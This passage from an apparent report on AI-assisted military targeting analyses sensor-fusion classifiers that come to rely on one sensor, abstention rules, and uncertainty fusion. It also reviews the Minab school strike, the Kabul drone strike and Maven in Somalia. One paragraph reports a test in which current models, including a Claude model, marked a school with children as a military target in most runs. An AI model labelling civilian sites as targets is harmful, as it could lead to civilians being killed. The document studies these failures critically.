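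A classifier can also abstain whenever its top score is low, but this works poorly if scores stay high in unfamiliar conditions. Shaya proposes a rule that ignores the scores and instead compares the radar's current angle with the angles in the library for each candidate type, passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The check is easy to run because the angle is always known. However, it has to cover every candidate, not only the type the network chose, because in Shaya's incomplete library the wrong labels were mostly types with images at exactly the right angle. Applied strictly, the rule would send every 60-degree image to an analyst, because ten types had no images at that angle. It would also not catch a vehicle that is absent from the library altogether.

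Abstaining protects a harmless object only if the rules of engagement do not presume that an unknown object is hostile.

### More varied training images

Adding examples of the difficult conditions to the training data improves accuracy, and it has given some of the largest gains. Stein and colleagues used image-generating software to add camouflage to their training photographs. This raised the score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9, closing about 44% of the gap to the score without camouflage. Covering parts of the photographs with plain black bars instead raised the score to 62.6, so a substantial part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

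The software imitated foliage and netting well but not special camouflage covers that it had rarely encountered. After the team adjusted it with 14 pairs of images based on real examples, its score for those covers reached 79.8, but its overall score dropped to 64.9. Preparing a classifier for one kind of concealment may therefore weaken it against another.

Eker and colleagues turned ordinary colour photographs from the new places into artificial infrared images. Training the detector on these and greyscale copies of the photographs raised its score on the similar collection from 50.8 to 62.4 and on the low-altitude one from 25.6 to as much as 41.6. Real infrared images gave higher scores, 67.5 and 52.3. One image generator lowered both scores, apparently because it shifted the vehicles so that their labels no longer matched their positions. The method needs photographs from the place where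 the detector will work, which a force may not have before a war.

### Learned shortcuts and written rules

Patriot's software misclassified a descending Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile because the jet met the software's hand-written criteria for one. A neural network can similarly misclassify an unfamiliar truck as a tank when the truck meets the conditions the network has learned for tanks.

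But nobody can read a network's weights the way the British board could read Patriot's criteria and recommend narrower ones. One of the networks that Li and colleagues examined has about 28 million weights, and no single weight stands for "grass". Researchers found the shortcut only by blanking out parts of the images and measuring the effect.

Written criteria are safer only if somebody inspects them and acts on the findings. Operational tests had shown before 2003 that Patriot misclassified targets, but the Army went to war without fully correcting the problem. Shaya's checks for whether a classifier relies on the background take two extra training runs per test, so a military buyer could require them before a crew receives the classifier.

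## Tests of learned sensor fusion

Adding a second sensor can help a classifier that fails on new ground or in new weather. Fog, for example, blinds a camera but hardly affects a radar. But training a network on both sensors doesn't ensure that it uses both. BEVFusion, a detector for self-driving cars, combines cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the LiDAR data lowered the detector's mean average precision (mAP) from 66.9 to 1.1 out of 100, although the cameras still worked.

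### Three ways to combine a camera and a radar

A learned system can combine camera and radar data at three stages, which Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) call early, mid-level and late fusion in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*.

Early fusion adds the raw radar measurements to the camera image as an extra layer, and one network processes both. The network can learn fine relationships between them, such as a strong echo from one corner of the visible shape. But it never produces separate answers for the camera and the radar, so its output can't show that the sensors disagree. Early fusion also needs accurate alignment, because a slightly misplaced echo may land on a different object.

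In mid-level fusion, a separate network for each sensor reduces its data to features, which are numbers that represent patterns such as edges or clusters of echoes. Another network combines the features and chooses a label. This preserves more of the information specific to each sensor, and the combining network can learn to give one sensor less weight. If the camera's features match a tank and the radar's match a truck, the network represents the conflict only as numbers that an operator can't interpret. Most recent camera-radar systems use this design, according to Zhou and colleagues.

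Late fusion keeps the sensors' data separate until near the output. In its simplest form, each sensor's network produces its own scores and a rule combines them. If the camera network gives 0.7 to "tank" and 0.3 to "truck", and the radar network gives 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.45 for "tank" and 0.55 for "truck". A display could show both sets of scores and reveal that they disagree, though many would show only "truck, 55%". But each network discards detail before the scores are combined, so the system can miss a vehicle that a faint outline and a faint echo, each too weak to report alone, might have revealed together.

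The term "late fusion" can mislead a buyer because researchers also use it for networks that join the two sets of features just before the final layer. Those networks have no separate camera label to display.

### How training creates dependence on one sensor

Suppose a network learns to distinguish ten vehicle types using thermal images and radar data, and the thermal images are easier to learn from.

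1. At first the network gives every type a score of about 0.1. The error is large, and the training program adjusts the weights in both sensors' parts of the network.
2. Small changes to the thermal part reduce the error more than small changes to the radar part, so the thermal part improves faster.
3. Before long, the thermal part alone gives the correct type a score of 0.98. In standard training, the correction is proportional to one minus that score, so it has shrunk from 0.9 to 0.02.
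4. The radar part learns from the same correction. It now receives a signal 45 times weaker than at the start, although it has barely begun to distinguish the vehicles.

The network labels nearly all the training examples correctly, so the training error does not reveal that the radar part is almost useless.

Researchers first noticed the problem as a loss of accuracy. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognize 400 human actions in videos. A network that used only the images was right 72.6% of the time. Adding the sound reduced this to 71.4%, and adding a map of the motion between frames as well reduced it to 70.0%. The larger networks could have matched the first one by ignoring the extra inputs, but they did not learn to do so. Wang and colleagues attributed the loss to overfitting, in which a network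 learns details of its training examples that do not recur elsewhere. The sound part overfitted sooner than the image part, so no single training schedule suited both.

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) measured how much a network depended on each of its inputs. They trained the network on colour and depth videos of hand gestures, with a branch for each input and connections between the branches, and then cut the connections. Without information from the other branch, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy and the depth branch lost only 1%, so the network was relying almost entirely on depth.

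In a second test by Wu and colleagues, each example had one coloured and one grey image of a handwritten digit. The colour was strongly linked to the digit in the training examples but not in the test. A network trained on the grey images alone was right 99% of the time, but one trained on both was right only 45% of the time because it had learned to rely on the colour. This is the same kind of shortcut as the ground texture in the radar images of vehicles, except that here the shortcut was a whole input.

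Besides ease of learning, chance probably also affects which input a network relies on. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that, for a simplified network, joint training can leave some inputs largely unlearned. In their proof, the network learns the input that happens to fit its part of the network better at the random starting weights. When Wu and colleagues gave networks two copies of the same input, the networks favoured neither copy on average over many training runs, but with two different inputs they consistently relied more on one. An easier input is therefore more likely to be favoured, though chance can still affect a particular run. If so, two networks with the same design and training data may depend on different sensors, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

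A network can also rely mostly on one sensor without making any errors on clean data. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, show this with a simple linear model. Suppose a camera and a radar both measure an object's length correctly, and the system adds 0.9 times the camera's figure to 0.1 times the radar's. Any two weights that add up to one give the right answer, so training on these data doesn't favour an even split. But if the camera's figure is later wrong by 2 metres, the result is wrong by 1.8 metres, while the same error in the radar's figure would change the result by only 0.2 metres.

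A detector can learn from its training data to depend on one sensor. Pedestrian detectors often combine colour and thermal cameras, and in the usual datasets every pedestrian shows up as warm in the thermal image, day and night. According to *MSCoTDet* (2024), detectors therefore learn to rely on the thermal image. *Causal Mode Multiplexer* (2024) gives the example of a firefighter who is obvious in the colour image but whose body heat does not reach the thermal camera. The detector misses the firefighter because it has learned to rule out a person wherever it detects no heat. A military system trained only on vehicles with warm engines could miss a vehicle with a cold engine for the same reason.

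### Tests with a missing or damaged sensor

Kim and Ghosh also ran one of the early tests of this weakness, on a detector that located cars with a camera and LiDAR. They added strong random noise to one sensor at a time and recorded the worse of the two results. Average precision on cars of moderate difficulty fell from 72.7 to 41.8.

Essl and colleagues compared BEVFusion with UniBEV and their own SB-BEVFusion, both designed to work when a sensor is missing. The table shows mAP on nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore.

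| Detector | Both sensors | LiDAR only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

UniBEV scored 35.0 without LiDAR, so the camera images contained much more information than BEVFusion could extract from them alone. BEVFusion is designed for both sensors to be present, so when one is missing, its later layers receive a pattern that did not occur in training.

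A test that damages only the less important sensor can give false reassurance. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) concludes that BEVFusion is robust to camera occlusion as long as the LiDAR is reliable, but we would expect the same result from any network that relies mostly on LiDAR.

The dominant sensor depends on which sensors are paired. Zhou and colleagues tested five systems that combine a camera with radar, some for detecting objects and some for estimating distances. Moderate damage to the camera images severely reduced performance, but damage to the radar data had much smaller effects, especially on object detection. The researchers attribute this partly to the systems' reliance on detailed camera features and partly to steps that filter out the sparse radar data or give it less weight. A system that barely reacts to damaged radar data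 may get little help from its radar when the camera fails, even if it seems robust.

In use, a sensor will more often be impaired than absent. Essl and colleagues simulated five kinds of damage at three levels. The next table shows BEVFusion's results on a broader score, which also counts errors in properties such as an object's position and speed. BEVFusion scored 70.3 on undamaged data.

| Simulated damage | Mild | Medium | Severe |
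|---|---|---|---|
| fewer LiDAR beams | 63.4 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| camera fog | 64.8 | 59.8 | 34.5 |
| motion blur | 66.9 | 58.7 | 49.9 |
| sensors misaligned in space | 58.4 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| sensors misaligned in time | 62.8 | 53.9 | 46.8 |

Mild misalignment in space cost 12 points, about twice as much as mild fog, even though both sensors were still producing good data.

BEVFusion scored 34.5 in severe fog and 53.6 with the camera data removed completely. If the simulated fog left the LiDAR data clean, as the label "camera fog" suggests, the detector would have done better in the fog with its cameras switched off. The gap was larger for SB-BEVFusion, which scored 35.7 in severe fog and 69.6 from LiDAR alone. It could work well without a camera, but it had no way to detect that the camera data was making its results worse.

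### From driving datasets to weapons

Most of the public evidence comes from cars because large driving datasets are free to use. The mechanism behind the dependence almost certainly applies to weapons too, because researchers have found it in work on videos, hand gestures, handwritten digits, pedestrians and cars, and nothing in the explanation is specific to roads.

The sizes of the losses do not apply to weapon systems. The nuScenes test uses ten common types of object, such as cars and pedestrians, none of which belongs to an enemy or is trying to hide. Its sensors are on one vehicle and observe objects at short range, whereas weapon sensors may be on different ships or aircraft and observe objects many kilometres away, which makes their data harder to match. A driving score also combines missed objects with false detections, while a weapon crew needs to know how often the system labels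 a friendly or civilian object as hostile.

A test of counter-drone cameras comes closer to a military task. Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) combined colour and thermal cameras in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*. Fusion scored 0.670 on the benchmark's main accuracy measure, compared with 0.604 for the thermal camera alone and 0.598 for the colour camera alone.

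But fusion also caused many more false alarms. The thermal camera alone reported a drone in 89.5% of the frames that contained one and in 10.9% of those that did not, compared with 94.8% and 30.7% for the fused system. (The colour camera's figures are not directly comparable, because its reported precision implies a much larger share of empty frames.) The fused system in effect used the "either" voting rule, because it ignored any sensor that detected nothing and relied on the other.

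The benchmark's main accuracy measure barely reflects the fused system's higher false-alarm rate, because almost every frame contains a drone, whereas in most real airspace almost none would. With 100 empty frames for every frame containing a drone, about one in 13 of the thermal camera's reports would be correct, compared with about one in 33 of the fused system's. The test's false-alarm rates are rough because it contained few empty frames, mostly in short runs. Even so, a force that bought the fused system for its higher accuracy could end up with far more false alarms than the thermal camera alone would produce.

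### When sensors contradict each other

A network can output its uncertainty along with its labels. In the evidential approach, which builds on Dempster–Shafer theory, the network can assign part of the belief from each sensor to "uncertain". Suppose the camera data yield 0.8 for "hostile" and the radar data yield 0.8 for "friendly", with the remaining 0.2 uncertain in each case. The table shows how three rules combine these values.

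| Rule | Hostile | Friendly | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| averaging | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| averaging after a discount for conflict | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The conflict between the two sensors is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the remainder, so the stated uncertainty falls from 0.2 to 0.11 even though the sensors contradict each other. *Compass* (2026) proves that, under this rule, each additional sensor that supplies any evidence lowers the uncertainty unless the conflict is total. The paper presents this as a guarantee of good behaviour when some sensors are missing. It would be a hazard for a weapon crew, because adding a second sensor that disagreed with the first would lower the uncertainty the system reports.

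*Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) prefers Dempster's rule because it "strictly penalizes conflicting evidence", but the fused answer does not show the conflict. A system could easily display the conflict value of 0.64 as a warning, since it has to calculate it anyway. A sensor with strong evidence also dominates the result, as *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) notes. This is useful when the other sensor is blind, but harmful when the dominant sensor is wrong.

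Suttorp and colleagues used the discount in the last row, which multiplies each sensor's belief by one minus the conflict, here 0.36, and moves the rest to "uncertain". It made no difference in their test because the conflict between the cameras never exceeded about 0.0000001. They also set the system to withhold its answer when uncertainty exceeded a threshold, but uncertainty never reached the lowest threshold they tried.

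Suttorp and colleagues attribute this partly to the benchmark, in which a drone is nearly always present, and partly to their decision to count a missed detection as ignorance. That decision is sensible when cloud blocks the camera, but it discards good evidence when the camera has a clear view. The method may still work on data in which the sensors really conflict, but this benchmark could not test that.

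A system that recognizes a conflict must still choose between answering, abstaining and asking for more data. *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts* (2026) points out that a model that always outputs a label hides this choice. The paper distinguishes between the accuracy gained by having a third source and how much of that gain the system can achieve when it must use only the first two sources to decide whether to request the third. The second figure matters more to a crew with a deadline, because a request takes time even if the new data is useless.

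*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes a system that can output a set of labels, such as "tank or truck", instead of a single one. It also shows how much evidence each sensor provided, so an operator can see which data to collect. This helps when a sensor is missing or cannot detect the target. It is less useful when data from two sensors support contradictory labels with high confidence, because neither sensor appears to lack evidence.

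### Language models given contradictory inputs

Multimodal language models, which accept both text and images, also have trouble with contradictions. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested 13 of them on text and images that conflicted with what the models had learned in training. When a text and an image also contradicted each other, which one a model followed was essentially arbitrary and varied with the model, the dataset and the order of the inputs. Changing the prompts mostly failed to help, but further training on suitable examples helped moderately.

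Models may also fail to report the contradiction. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) placed misleading text in photographs and asked two models whether the text fitted the scene. Gemini-2.5-Flash flagged 35.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o-mini flagged 13.9%. Both models were old by late 2026, so the rates for current models may differ.

Some conflict benchmarks are deliberately simple. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) describes one with five shapes and eight colours, in which the caption contradicts the picture. Such a test can show which input a model prefers without the complications of a real scene, but not how the model would weigh a blurred thermal image against a two-hour-old report that the vehicle is hostile. In that case, the right answer depends on how reliable and recent each input is.

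### Errors that two sensors share

The usual safety argument for a second sensor assumes that the two sensors fail independently. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes that a car have two separate sensing systems, one with cameras and one with radar and LiDAR. If each system fails with probability *p*, then under this assumption both fail with probability *p*².

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) shows how fragile this calculation is. A correlation of only 0.01 between the failures limits the improvement to a factor of about 100, however rarely each system fails. In the paper's experiments with networks that used data from the same sensor, the correlation was hard to reduce below 0.5, even with separate training data and different network designs. This is a reason not to count two networks on one camera as two channels. The correlation should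 be lower for a camera and a radar, since they measure different things.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) examines which faults defeat redundancy. Simple environmental problems often affect only one sensor, as when low sunlight blinds a camera but not a radar. But heavy rain or snow can degrade a camera and a LiDAR together. Weather can also combine with an existing defect. For example, a small crack in a lens lets in moisture, and the resulting distortion can look like natural clutter in the scene.

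Timing faults are harder to notice because the data look normal. Possenti and colleagues built a tool that simulates camera and LiDAR frames arriving 0.1 to 0.8 seconds late. In 0.8 seconds, a truck at 20 metres per second moves 16 metres, and an aircraft at 210 metres per second moves 168 metres. Fusion software may then treat one object as two, or combine the old position of one aircraft with the current position of another.

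Each sensor can also appear to work normally when there is a calibration error. If a camera points one degree away from the direction recorded in the software, its measurements are off by less than a metre at a distance of 50 metres but by about 175 metres at 10 kilometres. An error that would somewhat reduce a self-driving car's accuracy could therefore attach a weapon camera's label to the wrong radar track. Adding more sensors that rely on the same track match would not correct the mistake.

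Two networks can also learn the same mistake from shared training labels. Camera-radar systems that estimate distance, for example, usually learn from LiDAR measurements treated as correct. A systematic error in those measurements could affect what the system learns from both the camera and the radar. In military data, if an analyst mislabels a vehicle, every network trained on that label could learn the error.

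In tests, a single physical object has also misled two kinds of sensor at once. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a 2021 study that found this with cameras and LiDAR.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for dependence on one sensor is to remove sensors at random during training, so that the network has to learn to work with whatever remains. SB-BEVFusion trains on a mixture of examples with both sensors, with LiDAR alone and with cameras alone. Compared with BEVFusion, it gained 8 points of mAP with LiDAR alone and 19 with cameras alone, and lost nothing with both. UniBEV, whose design differs in other ways too, did better with cameras alone but scored 2.7 points lower than BEVFusion when both sensors worked.

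Training on missing sensors helps much less when a sensor is damaged than when it is missing. Averaged over the five kinds of damage, SB-BEVFusion kept 76.8% of its normal score and BEVFusion 74.9%. Kim and Ghosh instead trained with noise, adding it to one sensor at a time and correcting the network for whichever result was worse. This raised the score with a noisy sensor from 41.8 to 62.1 but reduced the score on clean data from 72.7 to 67.1. Training with noise in both sensors at once gave lower scores, 52.7 with one noisy sensor and 66.7 on clean data. A better layer for combining the features raised the score with a noisy sensor to 54.0 without special training, but reduced the clean score to 67.7.

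These gains apply mainly to the kinds of damage the designers anticipated. *SARFusion* (2026) makes this criticism of many existing methods, and *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) leaves combinations of several kinds of damage to future work. Smoke, vibration and a misaligned mount could easily occur together on a battlefield.

Separate classifiers give each sensor its own training signal, so the network has to keep learning from the weaker sensor after the stronger one has succeeded. Wang and colleagues added a classifier for each input and weighted each training signal according to how much that input was overfitting. Accuracy on the videos rose from 71.4% to 75.8%, which was also higher than with images alone. Wu and colleagues instead alternated normal training with steps that favoured the neglected input. Accuracy on the coloured digits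 rose from 45% to 91%, but on the hand gestures only from 79.8% to 80.2%. A more balanced network may therefore score only slightly higher in an ordinary test but be much safer when one input becomes misleading.

Separate classifiers also show when their results disagree, but they add computation. The two-camera drone detector ran at about 40 frames per second, compared with 80 for one camera. Forty frames per second is fast enough for video, but a small drone or missile may not have enough power for the extra computation.

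Reliability weights reduce the influence of a sensor that seems to be performing badly. SARFusion estimates the condition of the whole scene, then selects the camera, the LiDAR or both for each object. Combining the two levels makes sense because fog affects everything in view, while a tree may hide only one vehicle. Other methods add a small repair module to an existing detector, which avoids retraining the detector. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) reports that such modules improve results when sensors are damaged. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 4.4 mAP points in low light but only 1.2% when camera data drop out.

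Learned weights are only as good as the reliability estimates behind them. The calibration tests showed that a network's confidence can stay high in unfamiliar conditions, so a system that gives more weight to the more confident sensor may favour the less reliable one. Learned weights may also bring no benefit. In the counter-drone test, a small network that learned how much weight to give each camera did no better than a plain average, because the cameras' results almost never conflicted.

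Disagreement alarms compare sensors without determining which is right. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a simulated car that compares the outputs of its LiDAR, camera, radar and fusion software in pairs to detect missed, misplaced and misclassified objects. Possenti and colleagues recommend different checks for different faults. Comparing sensors can expose poor calibration, software faults call for checks on time stamps and frame order, and a damaged or dirty sensor may need its own health test.

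An alarm that sounds when two sensors disagree creates work for the crew. Suppose a camera and a radar each label vehicles as friendly or hostile, each is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. Among 400 vehicles, they will disagree on about 38 and both be wrong on about one. The alarm catches nearly all the errors, but the crew has to investigate almost a tenth of the vehicles. If the errors share a cause, both sensors will be wrong together more often, and the alarm will miss those errors.

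A system can also reject everything that only one sensor detects, which saves the crew this work but may lose real targets. *When One Modality Is Not Enough* (2026) reports figures for this trade-off from an aerial survey of red deer with colour and thermal cameras. The two detectors produced 94 tracks, of which 34 appeared in only one camera's data. Thirty-three of those were false, and the other was a stag that the thermal camera never detected. Requiring both cameras to agree would have removed all 33 false tracks but missed one of the 26 detectable animals. The researchers kept the stag by also accepting single-camera tracks that were long and confident enough. A weapon system with the same exception would rely on a single channel for those tracks.

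## Field records of AI-assisted targeting and automated driving

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. US Central Command had planned its strikes with Maven Smart System, Palantir targeting software that combines more than 150 data inputs. But the site's identity reportedly came from one outdated record, which listed it as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

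The fullest public account of the Pentagon's inquiry is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on anonymous officials involved in the inquiry, which the Pentagon had not released when the story appeared in September. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* and similar articles restate the same interviews, so their agreement adds no independent evidence.

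### How the school kept a military label

In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Military Times notes that the school also had a website and social media accounts.

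In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool not connected to the main targeting database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. A senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites reports that staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the record.

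Accounts of how old the evidence was are not fully consistent. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images from 2019 should have shown the wall and the playground, since commercial images showed both by 2018. Either the images were older than reported, they were too coarse, or someone looked at them and missed the changes. In the last case, the Minab strike would be partly a failure to interpret the evidence, and a newer image might not have helped.

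CNN's sources said that the system for developing targets also displayed messages warning Central Command that the intelligence was years old and needed rechecking. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of CNN's story, adds that a senior officer had to approve any target with such a message before it could go on the strike list. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were in a hurry to supply targets.

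Analysts had too little time to update thousands of records, so they began with mobile targets and those most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. This order made sense for protecting the force, because a launcher's recorded position can be useless within hours. Fixed sites had to wait, although their use can change, and the record for the base beside the school was more than ten years old.

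### One record, many reviewers

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military label stayed high throughout. If each reviewer started from the same record, their agreement was a common-cause error, like the hostile label that the ship copied from the shore battery in the port example.

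Suppose a list has 1,000 fixed sites, and ten of them have become civilian since their last update (all numbers are invented). If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a changed site, only about 0.3 of the ten would remain on the list on average, but if all five read only the record, all ten would remain. A single analyst who compared each record with a recent image and spotted 80% of the changes would leave two. At ten minutes per site, checking the whole list this way would take 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts.

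The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so a day's work for 21 people would have been a small part of the effort. But the calculation assumes that recent images of every site were available and that ten minutes per target is enough. It also leaves out the time needed to search for other evidence, such as the school's website.

Central Command's civilian-harm team might have made such a comparison, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that such reviews were routine but not mandatory. It is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about Minab.

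### Old data or reliance on software

Three weeks after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials blamed the mistake on a target list that people had built over decades. In their view, analysts missed the changes at the site or failed to enter them, and the software passed on the data it was given. The military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have exposed it.

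Early speculation centred on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Maven used to summarize documents. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that such a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target.

The officials who later described the inquiry agreed about the old data but also blamed reliance on Maven. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Maven had also cut some target-list preparation from hours to minutes. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

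These explanations are compatible. The old record explains why the label was wrong, and reliance on Maven may explain why nobody corrected it. If staff believed that the software checked the age of its data, they had less reason to check it themselves, which is a form of automation bias. Palantir can be right about its contract even if its customers used the product as if it did more.

It is less clear whether the reliance made a difference. CNN's sources said that warnings appeared and commanders overrode them. If those commanders knew that the record was stale, a belief that Maven would catch stale records cannot explain their decision, and haste is a better explanation. But the published accounts do not establish whether the warnings appeared in Maven or in another program, or whether the people who overrode them were those who expected Maven to find such problems. An officer who believed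 that a later step would check the data again might have overridden a warning more readily.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot tell how much protection it gives without knowing how many anomalies it missed and how many sound targets it questioned. Commanders in a hurry could also override its warnings, as they reportedly overrode warnings before Minab.

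A test by the research company Vals AI casts doubt on Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the error. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that the company gave current models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, including one that showed children on a playground, and asked them to mark or rank military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of ordinary runs. Results varied widely between developers.

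The models in this test had newer images than Central Command reportedly used, so newer images alone would not have been enough for a model that behaved this way. But the instruction to find targets may have encouraged the models to mark buildings. A model shown the old and new images together and asked what had changed might do much better. Its task would also differ from that of the general-purpose models in the test, which had to classify a whole site from scratch.

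### The death toll and the unreleased inquiry

Death counts differ. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy next to it. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. In March, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people had died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026).

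An officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April. Central Command kept it, and a US official told Cohen the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. By early July, nobody had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency to do the detailed review of imagery and other intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. In September a Pentagon spokesperson still said the incident was under investigation, although officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months.

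UN investigators concluded that month that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the report. Neither statement shows what the people who approved the target had seen.

Three facts would show which safeguard failed: the date of the last image anyone examined, the name of the program that displayed the warnings, and the reason the 2019 note had no effect. In July the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target and what happens after they do. If no such procedure existed, connecting the two databases would have moved the note to the right place without obliging anyone to act on it.

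### Kabul: fresh video, wrong reading

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews followed a white Corolla for about eight hours.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. The people watching him thought he was stopping to meet militants and loading explosives, but the containers he loaded probably held water.

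Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. He found no violation of the law of war. A child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but he thought someone not looking for a child could easily miss it. In his public account, he attributed the mistake to people interpreting video and other intelligence, and did not mention any AI system suggesting or labelling the target.

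White Corollas are very common in Kabul. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one car in 20 is a white Corolla and one in 100,000 is carrying a bomb. Even if the report about the model was certainly correct, it would multiply the odds by only 20, to about 1 in 5,000. The hours of observation could add to this only if Ahmadi's errands were more likely for a bomber than for an aid worker, and picking up colleagues and loading containers are consistent with both.

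The Kabul crews misunderstood current video of the right car, whereas the Minab planners had a label that no longer matched the place. Kabul is evidence that people can make a fatal identification error without software like Maven, so banning such software would not remove the problem. It also suggests that more time is not a sufficient safeguard, because eight hours of watching gave the crews more material to fit to their theory. But the Kabul strike was one decision, and a process that approves 1,000 targets in a few days can repeat the same kind of mistake many times before anybody learns of the first one.

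### Maven in Somalia

In *Maven's dawn*, a study Airwars published in November 2026, Shabibi (2026) examined Somalia and tried to look beyond single strikes. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, the US military introduced an early version of Maven there in December 2017. That version used computer vision to find people and vehicles in drone video. Its developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia.

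The study compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a news site's summary of The Intercept's version. The last row is deaths divided by strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
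| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

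Maven could have increased the number of strikes, since its purpose included finding more targets faster. If so, it could have led to more civilian deaths without becoming less accurate. The higher toll per strike comes closer to measuring misidentification, but the evidence for that increase is weak. The reported shares correspond to roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. A few strikes with many victims could also account for the 19 deaths.

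Other changes happened at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that the new directive also let US forces target anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group Al Shabab and required less coordination between agencies. Lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

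The new rules applied for about nine of the 24 months in the "before" period, so the comparison does not cleanly separate their effect from Maven's. A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven from the same months and under the same rules, but that would require records of which strikes used it. For an earlier investigation, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had relied on AI.

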